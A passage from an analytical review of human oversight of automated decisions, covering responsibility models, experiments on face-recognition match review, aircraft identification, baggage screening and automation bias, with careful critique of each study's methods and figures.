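- The evidence for real targets and for false ones follows two bell curves of equal width.
- The operator and the designers attach the same costs and benefits to each outcome.
- Those values do not depend on what the machine recommended.
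- The operator is rational and knows how good the machine is and where its threshold lies.
- Given the true state of affairs, person and machine observe uncorrelated properties, such as a target's appearance and its radar signature.

The last assumption matters most for security work. It fits a soldier with binoculars beside a radar, but not an officer comparing the same two photographs the software has just compared. When the person's evidence largely repeats the machine's, the model generally overstates how much a rational person can add. The assumption about values is also doubtful, since an operator who wrongly overrides a machine may get more blame than one who makes the same mistake by following it.

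Douer and Meyer applied the model to an imaginary weapon that detects objects, classifies them as targets or not, and attacks. The operator makes the final decision on every attack, and one object in five is a real target. The operator's share falls below 20% when the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and is close to zero when the machine is more than three times as sensitive. If the two are equally sensitive, the share is between 40% and 60% when both are good and between 60% and 80% when both are poor, because a poor machine gives the operator little reason to change her mind.

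The share can rise when the machine and the operator have different priorities. When the machine was three times as sensitive as the operator but their response criteria differed by a factor of more than ten, the share rose from under 10% to between 40% and 50%. A machine built to put avoiding missed targets above almost everything else is much less useful to an operator who fears hitting civilians, however well it distinguishes targets from civilians.

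The model also gives the same share whether the operator is in the loop or on the loop, because she receives the same information either way. This result depends on the model leaving out time. An operator on the loop who has ten seconds to stop an attack may not manage it, but an operator in the loop can take longer because the weapon cannot attack without her approval.

Douer and Meyer conclude that demands to keep a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". The calculation supports part of this conclusion, because it shows that a weapon could satisfy a rule that a person must approve every shot even if the person's decisions added almost nothing to the machine's. This result holds for a rational operator under the assumptions above, but real operators may behave differently.

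### Two laboratory tests

The rectangle experiments tested the model. In the first, 60 students in Tel Aviv each worked with a poor light and a good one. Half judged rectangles whose lengths overlapped heavily, which gave them a sensitivity of 1. The other half had an easier task, with a sensitivity of 2.3. In the second experiment, 30 students with the hard task used two good lights. One had the threshold that suited the students' payoffs. The other turned red for nearly every defective item, but also for 65% of the intact ones.

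| Student's sensitivity | Light's sensitivity | Light's threshold | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | suited to payoffs | 69% | 77% |
| 2.3 | 1.0 | suited to payoffs | 87% | 85% |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | suited to payoffs | 47% | 60% |
| 1.0 | 2.3 | suited to payoffs | 12% | 46% |
| 1.0 | 2.3 | suited to payoffs (second experiment) | 12% | 43% |
| 1.0 | 2.3 | too ready to turn red | 73% | 85% |

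The predictions and measurements have a correlation of 0.98 across the six conditions. But weak students with a good, well-adjusted light took nearly four times the share the model predicted. This combination matters most for advanced systems, where the machine is much better than the person.

Those students would have done better to ignore the rectangles and copy the light. Their combined sensitivity with the light was 2.0, while the light's alone was 2.3. Douer and Meyer attribute this to overconfidence. In the second experiment, the students treated the light as worth odds of less than three to one, when it was worth seven to one. In 1,000 items, criteria like theirs would correct about 39 of the light's mistakes and overturn about 58 of its correct answers. A perfect player would correct only a quarter as many mistakes but get a better overall result.

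So these students trusted the machine too little, but an officer who has seen only correct alerts for a month might not. The students learned after every rectangle whether they had been right, 40% of the items were defective, and overriding the light carried no penalty unless they were wrong.

### The dairy control room

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the measure to a cheese factory in Israel. The factory has 30 milk containers, each with a sensor that alerts the control room when the container is empty. The operator then presses a button to flush the container with detergent. About once a month, a sensor short-circuits and reports that a container is empty when it still holds milk. If the operator flushes it, the detergent ruins the milk, which costs 5,040 shekels on average. If the operator instead climbs the ladder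 to check and the container is empty, the delay costs 750 shekels.

An alert is correct 99.975% of the time. Operators estimated that they could correctly remember whether a container was empty about 90% of the time. If an alert arrives when the operator believes there is milk left, there is still a 99.775% chance that the container is empty. Flushing then has an expected cost of about 11 shekels (0.00225 × 5,040), compared with about 748 for going to check. The operator should therefore flush regardless of what he remembers. Since the alert alone determines his decision, his share is zero.

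The researchers described a case to five people at the factory. A shift supervisor had filled a container half an hour earlier and then left the room for another task. A false alert arrived, the operator flushed the container, and the factory lost 10,000 shekels. A control-room operator thought the operator in the case had acted mostly correctly. The other four, who were the supervisor, the chief financial officer, the quality manager and a production worker, all held him responsible. With five respondents this is only an anecdote, but it is an example of a person being blamed for following a machine when he was right to do so.

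The managers were partly right, though. Checking becomes worthwhile once the chance of a false alert reaches about 13%, which would take evidence of roughly 600 to 1 that the container still held milk. The operator's ordinary memory provides evidence of 9 to 1. But a container holds enough milk for about four hours of production, so somebody who knew this one had been full half an hour earlier might well have had evidence that strong. The calculation treats the operator's information as equally good in every case, but here a colleague had much better information.

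Still, asking the supervisor about every alert would have been a poor rule. The factory gets roughly 3,900 correct alerts for each false one, so the calls would be worthwhile only if each cost less than about 1.3 shekels. Showing the time of the last filling next to the alert would give the operator the same information at almost no cost, and with it a reason to override on the rare occasions when he should.

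### What the number measures

An officer who decides every case by tossing a coin scores 1, the maximum, because knowing the software's result does not help an outsider predict her decision. A careful officer who examines every case, and rightly agrees with excellent software, scores close to 0. An officer who reverses every recommendation also scores 0, since her decisions are perfectly predictable. The score measures influence and does not measure the quality of anyone's judgment.

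It isn't a perfect measure of influence either. If an officer and the software each judged every case correctly and independently, they would always agree, and she would score 0 even though the software had no effect on her decisions. Finding out whether the software influenced her requires knowing what she would have decided without it.

The result can depend heavily on which cases are counted. Suppose software scans 10,000 faces and raises ten alerts, and the officer rejects one of them. Her share is about 0.05 if all the faces are counted, but 1 if only the alerts are. The software's output is the same for all ten alerts, so it cannot explain why she accepted nine and rejected one. An agency could publish either figure.

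The measure also does not account for the stakes of each decision. If an operator overrides one recommendation in 10,000, with the recommendations evenly balanced, the share is about 0.0015, yet that one override could be the order not to fire on an airliner. A share near zero is a good reason to ask whether the operator's last word means anything in practice, but an inspector would still need to look at the cases in which the machine was wrong.

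### Conditions for effective oversight

Philosophers and lawyers have asked what a person needs in order to oversee a machine well. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) derive four conditions from the aim of reducing risk. The person needs *causal power*, the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it, and *epistemic access*, enough knowledge of the situation to see the risk and what would reduce it. She also needs *self-control*, the ability to choose an action and carry it through, and *fitting intentions*, the desire to do the job properly. On their account, the first three are enough to make her morally responsible.

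An operator may only seem to have causal power. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-option" for a broken stop button and for an intervention that others routinely disregard. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment with a simulated drone crash, in which overseers who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one.

The models cover part of this list. They assume causal power, because the person's choice always takes effect. They handle epistemic access best. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much knowledge is "sufficient", since that depends on the context, but the calculations can supply a figure. The dairy operator could press the button or walk to the container, and nothing suggests that he was careless or ill-intentioned. He lacked knowledge, and the amount he lacked can be stated as the difference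 between 9 to 1 and 600 to 1.

The mathematical models almost entirely omit self-control. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, but in the models each operator's sensitivity stays the same from the first minute of a shift to the eighth hour.

These models represent the overseer's intentions only as costs and benefits, and their standard assumptions leave out an important way those intentions can go wrong. Sterz and colleagues point out that accountability can make an overseer more attentive, but that one who has to file a report after every override may let a bad recommendation stand. Her reluctance to override then depends on what the machine recommended, which the standard assumptions rule out.

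*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two necessary conditions for such control, which apply to the whole system of people and machines. The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons or facts were different. The paper gives the example of software that was very successful at telling wolves from huskies but turned out to be detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have identified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

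A record of agreements and overrides can easily miss a failure like this. If every wolf in the test pictures stands in snow, the software and anyone who follows it will get excellent results. The entropy measure averages over cases that have come up, whereas tracking depends on what would happen in cases that may not have. An alert triggered by a wanted man's brother is a similar failure. The system is responding to a family resemblance, but the reason for stopping someone is that he is the man the police are looking for.

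The condition leaves open whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that they could be a designer's or a legislator's as well as an operator's, and that people may disagree about which are relevant. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) warns that "proximal tracking can be impeccable while distal tracking fails". For example, a border tower could do exactly what the agent using it wants and still exceed the limits that lawmakers intended.

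The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understands what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. That person need not have the last word. A weapon could meet both conditions without anyone approving individual shots, if a commander who understood it well used it only where it was reliable, and it could fail them even if an operator approved every shot. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody in that organisation has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility, and no calculation from the operator's decisions would reveal this.

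## Experiments in which people check face-recognition matches

A reviewer can let a false match through in two ways. She may compare the photographs and make the same mistake as the software, or she may notice that the faces differ but accept the match because the software reported it. Hiding the software's result would prevent only the second error. Experimenters can therefore help distinguish these errors by testing people without the result, or by asking for a judgment before revealing it.

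In an early test, reported in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) used software that screens passport applications for fraud by searching a large database for faces like the applicant's. People choosing from its lists of candidates made mistakes on more than half of the adult faces and more than 60% of the children's. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students. Carragher and Hancock (2022) give more detail on these results in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*. When the right face was among the eight on a list, people found it 45% of the time, and when it wasn't, they correctly rejected all eight 45% of the time. This task is harder than checking a single match, because the software fills the list with look-alikes and the person must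 decide which, if any, is right.

### Checking a match without knowing that it is one

Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) gave 801 untrained volunteers a simpler task in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition*, a study funded by the US Department of Homeland Security. The researchers ran four commercial algorithms of similar accuracy on passport-style photographs of about 2,100 people. For each algorithm, they found the thresholds at which it would wrongly match one in 1,000 pairs of different people, one in 10,000, one in 100,000 and one in a million. These four thresholds divide false matches into three bands, from pairs of faces that are fairly alike to pairs that are extremely alike.

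The researchers took the three highest-scoring pairs from each band, leaving out twins. Each volunteer saw 12 pairs chosen with one algorithm. Nine pairs (three from each band) showed different people, and three showed the same person. The volunteers rated each pair on a seven-point scale from "different people" to "same person". They had no time limit, and nobody told them what the algorithm had concluded.

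Participants accepted about 8.5% of the false matches in the lowest band, 10% in the middle one and 21% in the strictest. Their sensitivity (d-prime) fell from 1.81 to 1.24. In their discussion, Edakoth and colleagues write that detection "dropped by more than half" at the strictest setting, but their own tables show that it fell from about 91% to 79%, while the acceptance rate for false matches more than doubled.

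The volunteers did worst on the pairs that the software scored as most alike. Deference cannot explain this decline, because they had no recommendation to defer to. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the software's, they would have accepted about the same share of pairs in every score band. Their errors were therefore not independent of the software's, even though they judged in the ideal order, before seeing any answer.

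Results also differed by algorithm. In the strictest band, volunteers accepted about 17% of the false matches from each of two algorithms, 24% from a third and 29% from the fourth. Edakoth and colleagues conclude that some algorithms suit human review better than others, and that buyers should take this into account. This is sensible, but each percentage comes from only three pairs of faces, so a single pair of near-doubles could make an algorithm's matches look much harder to check than they are.

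The volunteers also did badly on true matches, accepting only 67%. If reviewers like these had checked the nine alerts at Harlesden, at the rates for the strictest band, they would on average have rejected 2.6 of the eight true alerts and had about an 80% chance of rejecting the one false alert. About three in four of their rejections would therefore have been wrong. Real officers may well do better, since the researchers chose the true matches that the software scored as least similar. But the researchers also counted "I am not sure" as a rejection, and an unsure officer may still stop someone, as in Shaun Thompson's case.

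### What a stricter threshold does

Even if people catch a smaller share of the software's mistakes at strict settings, a police force shouldn't loosen the threshold and rely more on its officers. To see why with a rough calculation, suppose the software makes 10 million comparisons between different people.

| Band of false matches | Software's false matches | Share that reviewers accept | False matches left after review |
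|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 9,000 | 8.5% | about 770 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 900 | 10.4% | about 94 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 90 | 21% | about 19 |

At the loosest threshold, a force would get the false matches in all three bands, and reviewers would accept nearly 900 of them. At the threshold of one in 100,000, it would get only those in the bottom row, and reviewers would accept about 19. (About ten more pairs would score above that band, where the volunteers saw no false matches. Even if reviewers accepted all ten, the total would be only 29.) These figures are only an illustration. The experiment used the hardest pairs in each band, so reviewers would probably catch more false matches in practice.

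Edakoth and colleagues warn that strict settings increase the risk in policing. This is true for a person whom the software has already matched wrongly, because the reviewer is more than twice as likely to confirm the mistake under strict settings. But those settings also wrongly match far fewer people. The stricter threshold had little downside in this study, since the algorithms missed at most 1% of true matches at every setting, whereas the reviewers rejected a third of those they saw.

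Live police systems run at much stricter settings than any in the experiment. At London Bridge in July 2026, the Metropolitan Police compared about 28,000 faces with a watchlist of 18,251 people, making roughly 500 million comparisons. Software that wrongly matched one pair in a million would have raised about 500 false alerts, but the force counted none. The rare false alerts that reach an officer are therefore likely to show people who look more alike than most of the pairs the volunteers saw, and Edakoth and colleagues expect reviewers to do even worse on these.

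### When reviewers see the machine's answer

Earlier experimenters mostly put a label beside each pair of photographs and measured how much it influenced people's decisions. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018) reports three experiments in which labels from an imaginary system were correct on 60% of pairs, wrong on 20% and "unresolved" on the rest. People did worse on the wrongly labelled pairs, even when told to ignore the labels.

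Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested 376 volunteers on 12 difficult pairs of faces, half showing the same person. Some volunteers saw no labels. The others saw "same person" or "different people" beside each pair and believed the label came from a computer or from another human. For each pair, half of these volunteers saw one label and half saw the other, so the labels contained no information.

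| Label shown | False matches accepted | True matches accepted | Sensitivity | Response criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The label changed how much resemblance people needed to see before answering "same". The label had no clear effect on how well they told the faces apart, which counts against the idea that labels make people stop looking. Labels from a human had almost exactly the same effect as labels from a computer, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify faces than a computer's.

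These volunteers may not have shown automation bias. They couldn't have known that the labels were worthless, and a rational person's response criterion also shifts after a fairly reliable alert. With a system that is right 95% of the time, the rational shift would be much larger than the one Howard and colleagues measured. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (2022), the same laboratory found that the software's answers had more influence when surgical masks covered the faces. This is also reasonable, up to a point, because people had less to see.

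Carragher and Hancock made the task more realistic in five experiments. They based the labels on the output of a real algorithm, and in most of the experiments they told people exactly how accurate the system was. Each person first judged 84 pairs alone and then another 84 with the system's help, or without it in a control group. Systems that were more than 90% accurate improved people's scores considerably, but the average person with help always did worse than the system alone.

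In the last experiment, the system got 90.5% of the pairs right, making eight mistakes in 84. For one group, Carragher and Hancock placed those mistakes on pairs that more than 89% of people judge correctly unaided. If the only problem were that people and the system make the same mistakes, this group should have caught nearly all eight. Instead, its members often accepted the system's wrong answers on faces they could have told apart. They also overruled many of its correct answers.

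People can make mistakes even when the software helping them makes none. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which the software judged all 160 pairs of faces correctly. The 110 volunteers in the main experiments knew that it had scored over 99.9% in earlier tests. Each volunteer judged every pair alone and then again with the software's answer. None of them got every pair right, although they could have done so by copying the software.

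Half of these volunteers saw a similarity score and the other half saw only "match" or "mismatch". The two groups became equally good at telling faces apart, but the group without scores leaned more towards "match", even in their first judgment of each pair, before they saw the software's answer. By then they had seen its answers to dozens of earlier pairs, so a judgment made before seeing the software's answer to a case may still be influenced by its earlier answers. Another 111 people who never saw any computer output leaned towards "match" about as much as the group without scores, so the scores may have made people less likely to answer "match".

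### Mistakes people share and answers they give up

In two recent experiments, people answered before they saw the software's conclusion, which makes it possible to count directly how often false advice gets through in each of the two ways.

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds each. After each pair disappeared, participants said whether the faces matched, then saw the software's answer and answered again. They knew that the software was right 92.3% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 65.3% before seeing the software's answer to 78.9% after. It improved more with two seconds of viewing than with ten, but people did not accept the software's mistakes significantly more often with the shorter viewing.

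In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) left the photographs on the screen and used an algorithm that was right 92.5% of the time. In one part of the experiment, 86 people judged 40 pairs each, and the algorithm's answer appeared only if it contradicted theirs. Their first answers were right about 88% of the time.

The table follows what happened when the software was wrong. The counts for Hua and colleagues are partly estimates from their published percentages.

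| | Software's mistakes shown to people | Person had already made the same mistake | Person was right, then gave way | Person was right and stood firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues | 774 | about 430 | 138 | about 205 |
| Kokje and colleagues | 258 | 66 | 31 | 161 |

In both experiments, people missed the software's mistakes more often because they would have made the same mistakes on their own than because they deferred to the software. The proportions depend on which mistakes the software makes. Hua and colleagues assigned the mistakes to the pairs of faces that a real algorithm had found hardest to classify, while Kokje and colleagues used an algorithm's real errors. If the software made mistakes mainly on faces that people find easy, as Carragher and Hancock arranged, deference would account for a much larger share of the missed mistakes.

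Most of the people who abandoned those 138 answers had good reason to yield, even though the changes look like plain failures of oversight. Even when people called their first answer definite, they were right only 74% of the time, far less often than the software. When the software's answer differed from theirs, they changed their minds in about half the cases where the software was right and about four in ten where it was wrong. Overall, they trusted the software too little and were poor at telling good advice from bad.

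Kokje and colleagues also had the same people judge other pairs with the algorithm's answer beside the photographs from the start. They accepted 28% of its mistakes, hardly more than the 26% they made on their own when they answered first. Seeing the algorithm's answer afterwards raised that 26% to 38%, because people who had been right could change their minds, while those who had been wrong got no warning. The researchers point out that answering first looks better if the mistakes shared by the person and the machine are left out. But the reviewer's job is to catch the machine's mistakes, and the shared ones harm the public just as much.

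Answering before they saw the algorithm's answer helped people accept correct advice more often. Their final accuracy was 93.2%, slightly above the algorithm's 92.5%, but not significantly better than when they saw its answer from the start. The algorithm was wrong on only three pairs in each block of 40, so the comparison of how often people missed its mistakes is also uncertain.

### Scores, candidate lists and criminal records

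Police software often shows a similarity score. Officers could in principle use it to judge how far to trust a match, since a score just above the threshold deserves less trust than one far above it. Mueller and colleagues found that people did use scores this way, changing their confidence less when the score was close to the threshold, but this did not make them more accurate.

*Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the algorithm's scores raised people's accuracy by about one percentage point, and only when the algorithm was right. Telling people that the same algorithm was 95% accurate, 70% accurate or of unknown accuracy made no significant difference to their overall performance.

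Across these conditions, people did about 19 points worse when the algorithm was wrong than when it was right, and Kokje and colleagues note that they did worse with wrong advice than with none. But the algorithm was wrong on only 14 pairs, which were probably hard for people too, so comparing them with an average over easier pairs exaggerates the harm done by the advice.

A high score can make two faces look more alike without making people much more likely to pick that candidate. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) had 149 people compare a picture of a robber with three candidates, none of whom was known to be the culprit. The researchers randomly gave the candidates scores of 98, 90 and 84. On a seven-point similarity scale, people rated the top-scoring face 4.2 and the lowest-scoring one 3.2, but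 they picked the three candidates about equally often. Only a quarter said none of the three was the robber.

A criminal record had more effect on whom people chose. In another search, Stewart and Kukucka randomly described one candidate as having committed similar crimes, one as having been in prison at the time and one as a military veteran. People most often picked the candidate said to have committed similar crimes. This complicates the case for separate evidence, because a suspect's past convictions are information that the software did not use, but they do not show whether two faces belong to the same person. If an officer lets them affect the comparison, the faces may look more alike because the officer already suspects the person, and the resemblance may then seem to confirm the suspicion. Each person did only one search of each kind, and most did badly on an attention check, so the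 size of these effects is uncertain.

How the software displays its candidates may matter more than the similarity scores. Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, copied the Italian police system, which always returns 50 faces in order of similarity. They tested 180 untrained people, who studied a face for five seconds and then searched for it in the list. When the face was missing, people wrongly picked someone 28% of the time if the screen showed a grid of faces, and about 40% of the time if it showed them one or four at a time. Showing similarity percentages made no significant difference overall. The volunteers could look at the original picture again, but the task still relied partly on memory, whereas an officer compares two pictures on a screen.

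### How much reviewers differ

Accuracy varies greatly from person to person, which average scores don't show. Carragher and Hancock cite an earlier test in which individual passport officers scored from 57% to 95%, though as a group they did no better than untrained people. When an agency says that "an officer checks every match", that officer could be barely more accurate than chance or nearly always right.

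Some groups are reliably good at checking matches. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (2023), students scored 46% on a candidate-list test modelled on passport work, forensic examiners scored 69%, and "super-recognisers", people with exceptional natural ability, scored 76%. With only seven super-recognisers, the gap between them and the examiners could easily be due to chance. But both groups did far better than the passport officers whom White and colleagues tested, so job title and daily practice are poor substitutes for measuring ability.

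Good face-matchers also seem to use the software better. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (2024) found that people who did well with the software's help tended to be those who had done well alone. Mueller and colleagues found that better face-matchers also closed more of the gap between their unaided score and a perfect one.

Reviewers who are better at recognizing faces may be less independent of the software they check. David Dobolyi, of the University of Colorado Boulder, and colleagues measured the face-recognition ability of nearly 4,000 people and compared human judgments of similarity with those of six algorithms. The people with the highest scores agreed with the algorithms most, according to CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026). Dobolyi argues that agencies need to measure each reviewer's ability, just as they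 measure the software's.

Agreement between a skilled reviewer and the software is a problem only if the reviewer's remaining mistakes involve the same look-alikes that the software wrongly matches. A police force could check this by testing its officers on a mix of true and false matches from its own system, instead of on a general test of face recognition. An officer with a slightly lower general score might catch more of the system's false matches.

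### From volunteers to officers

Most of these experiments used clear, front-facing photographs, but police often have a still from a surveillance camera or a live picture of someone walking past in poor light. Edakoth and colleagues accept that image quality is probably worse at work than in their study, and that it affects both people and algorithms. With a poor image, a person might find the comparison harder, or might spot an obvious mistake that the software made because of a shadow. Experiments with good photographs cannot show how often each happens.

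Nearly all the participants were untrained volunteers with nothing at stake. Trained examiners would probably catch more errors, but many agencies assign reviewers who have no formal training in comparing faces. The volunteers are a reasonably fair comparison for those reviewers.

The mix of cases is the least realistic feature. In the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues, nine of every 12 pairs showed different people, which may have encouraged the volunteers to say "different". At a border or on a police deployment, most of the matches an officer sees are correct. Mueller and colleagues cite an experiment in which people missed about a quarter of the mismatches when half the pairs were mismatched, and nearly half of the mismatches when a tenth of the pairs were.

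Kokje and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant change in accuracy when they cut the share of mismatches from 50% to 10% and then 5%, with an algorithm's advice on screen. But at the two lower rates, a block of 40 pairs contained only four or two mismatches, so the result depended heavily on how hard those few pairs were. People became more willing to say "match" as mismatches grew rarer, which is a sensible response to the odds but makes the occasional false match easier to miss.

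None of the volunteers could ask for a passport or other separate evidence, as an officer in the street often can.

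## Experiments in which people receive wrong advice on targets, baggage and data

In face matching, people missed many of the software's mistakes because they would have made the same ones alone. Reviewers should be harder to mislead when they can settle a case with a rule, such as a chart of enemy wing shapes. Other tasks require a choice between two reasonable methods, so there is no mistake to find. Experimenters have given people wrong or arbitrary advice on both kinds of task.

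### Friend or enemy aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. The two sides' aircraft differed in the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. Participants first practiced on five pictures, with feedback and no time limit. They then had seven or ten seconds for each of ten test pictures, in which some features were partly or completely hidden.

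Participants gave their own answer first. In eight of every nine trials, they then saw a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. They read either that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training or that it was still in training. The researchers set the recommendations at random, so both kinds of adviser were wrong half the time.

People switched their answers after 23% of recommendations. Random advice contradicts half of all first answers, so if people switched only when contradicted, they did so in nearly half of those cases. They had little reason to trust their own answers, because in practice they had averaged 2.65 correct out of five, when guessing would give 2.5. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, so a high switching rate does not by itself show automation bias.

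Horowitz and Kahn mainly studied how a person's background in AI affects switching answers after an AI recommendation. They estimated that people with the least background switched after 20% of recommendations, people with a little more after 25%, and those with the most after 16%. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their knowledge. But their measure counts every switch, including switches from a wrong answer to a right one. The estimated decline also depends on relatively few people, since three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on an index of AI background that ran up to 0.86.

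In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, were given the same task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Its measure of errors includes only cases in which the advice came from the AI and the picture was one of the easier ones, which showed enough for a careful person to work out the answer.

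| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Average practice score | 52% | 77% |
| Easier trials with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to follow wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Did not switch after correct advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

The percentages are shares of all trials, including those with the other kind of advice. After adjustment for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI, the chance of following wrong advice was 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets.

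Kahn and colleagues call the bottom row algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. This is very doubtful, because the row includes everyone who did not switch, even people whose first answer was already right. About half the trials gave correct advice, so their conclusion would mean that people rejected it nine times in ten. They acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the system from confidence in a first answer.

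The groups may also differ more than the similar percentages suggest. If half the advice was correct, the public switched roughly 80 or 90 times to a right answer and 143 times to a wrong one. The cadets switched perhaps 30 or 40 times to a right answer and 20 times to a wrong one, even though they probably had fewer wrong answers to correct. On these rough estimates, the advice made the public less accurate and the cadets slightly more accurate.

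Kahn and colleagues think military education probably helped the cadets, though they say they cannot prove it. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising the aircraft and so had less reason to defer. The gap remained after the adjustment for practice scores, but five pictures are a crude test of skill. The samples also differ in other ways. Fewer than half of the cadets invited took part, for a tiny amount of course credit, and the public had answered in 2022, before AI chatbots came into wide use. The cadets were also students answering a survey, and no real aircraft were at risk.

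Cadets switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been tested extensively, while the matched public barely distinguished between the two descriptions. Officers should respond to evidence of testing, but the descriptions in this experiment had nothing to do with accuracy, so the cadets' good habit made them easier to mislead with an exaggerated description. An army that teaches officers to rely on test results also has to make sure that the results are reported honestly.

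### Explosives that the software misses

The aircraft experiments measure only errors of commission, because nobody had to notice something the adviser had failed to flag. Baggage screeners do have to notice items that the software misses. At some airports, software marks areas of an X-ray image that may contain explosives, and the screener decides what to do with the bag. Few researchers have studied how screeners use such alerts, according to *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, although airports were already testing similar software for guns and knives.

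Signal detection theory provides a standard for judging these experiments. Suppose a screener has a sensitivity (d-prime) of 2 and, without help, sets her response criterion midway between the averages for harmless bags and bags with explosives. The software flags 90% of explosives and 10% of harmless bags, and its mistakes are unrelated to hers. An alert should then multiply her odds that a bag contains explosives by nine, and no alert should divide them by nine. If she makes the best use of both sources, the results are as follows.

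| | Screener alone | Screener with software |
|---|---|---|
| Explosives caught, overall | 84% | 93% |
| Explosives caught when the software misses them | 84% | 46% |
| Harmless bags stopped | 16% | 7% |

With the software, the screener catches more explosives overall and stops fewer harmless bags. But she lets through more than half of the explosives that the software misses, most of which she would have caught alone. Like the ideal inspector with the warning light, she shows no automation bias. To demonstrate automation bias in screeners, an experimenter would have to find that they miss even more unflagged explosives than this calculation predicts.

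The public might still object to the 46%. The overall improvement assumes that the software misses one explosive in ten. If an attacker learned which materials it tends to miss and packed a bomb accordingly, the 46% figure would apply every time, and the screener would do better to ignore the software.

False alarms make an alert weaker evidence of an explosive. If the software flagged 30% of harmless bags instead of 10%, an alert would multiply the odds of an explosive by only three, and the screener should require stronger evidence from the image before stopping the bag. She would then catch 94% of the flagged explosives instead of 98%. Researchers use the term "cry-wolf effect" for the tendency to disregard an alarm that is often wrong. Some of that disregard is justified, but it becomes dangerous when the screener stops examining the flagged bags at all.

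*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that screeners detect a smaller share of threats when threats are rare, and people checking faces show a similar effect. An experiment in which many bags contain threats will therefore tend to overstate the share of threats that screeners catch at work.

### When correcting the machine takes effort

In some review tasks, people can look up the correct answer. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 people in the United States tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted. Participants judged whether each figure was correct. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves to control the mistakes. Everyone saw the same ten tables, and the results come from the last seven, in which four suggestions were wrong and three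 were right.

Half the participants only had to mark an AI suggestion as wrong. The others also had to enter the correct value, and they marked fewer suggestions as wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, cites this as evidence of automation bias, because people corrected fewer of the AI's errors when doing so took extra effort.

The people who had to enter a value rejected fewer correct suggestions as well as fewer wrong ones, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. The difference in accuracy disappeared once the researchers adjusted for factors such as age and time spent on the task. The extra work seems to have made people demand more evidence before objecting, without making them noticeably worse at telling correct suggestions from wrong ones. A rule that officers must file a report after every override would therefore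 probably prevent some mistaken overrides as well as some justified ones.

The type of mistake mattered far more than the extra step. Participants caught 82% of errors such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the definitions, although the definitions were on the screen. In one table the suggestion was correct but looked wrong to anyone without some technical knowledge, and only 21% of people accepted it. Checking a suggestion can therefore require anything from comparing two numbers to knowing the subject.

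Beck and colleagues also varied whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong. This made no meaningful difference to how people treated the next seven. A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference either, but the bonus was small and most people could not win it, so this result is weak evidence about how serious consequences would affect people.

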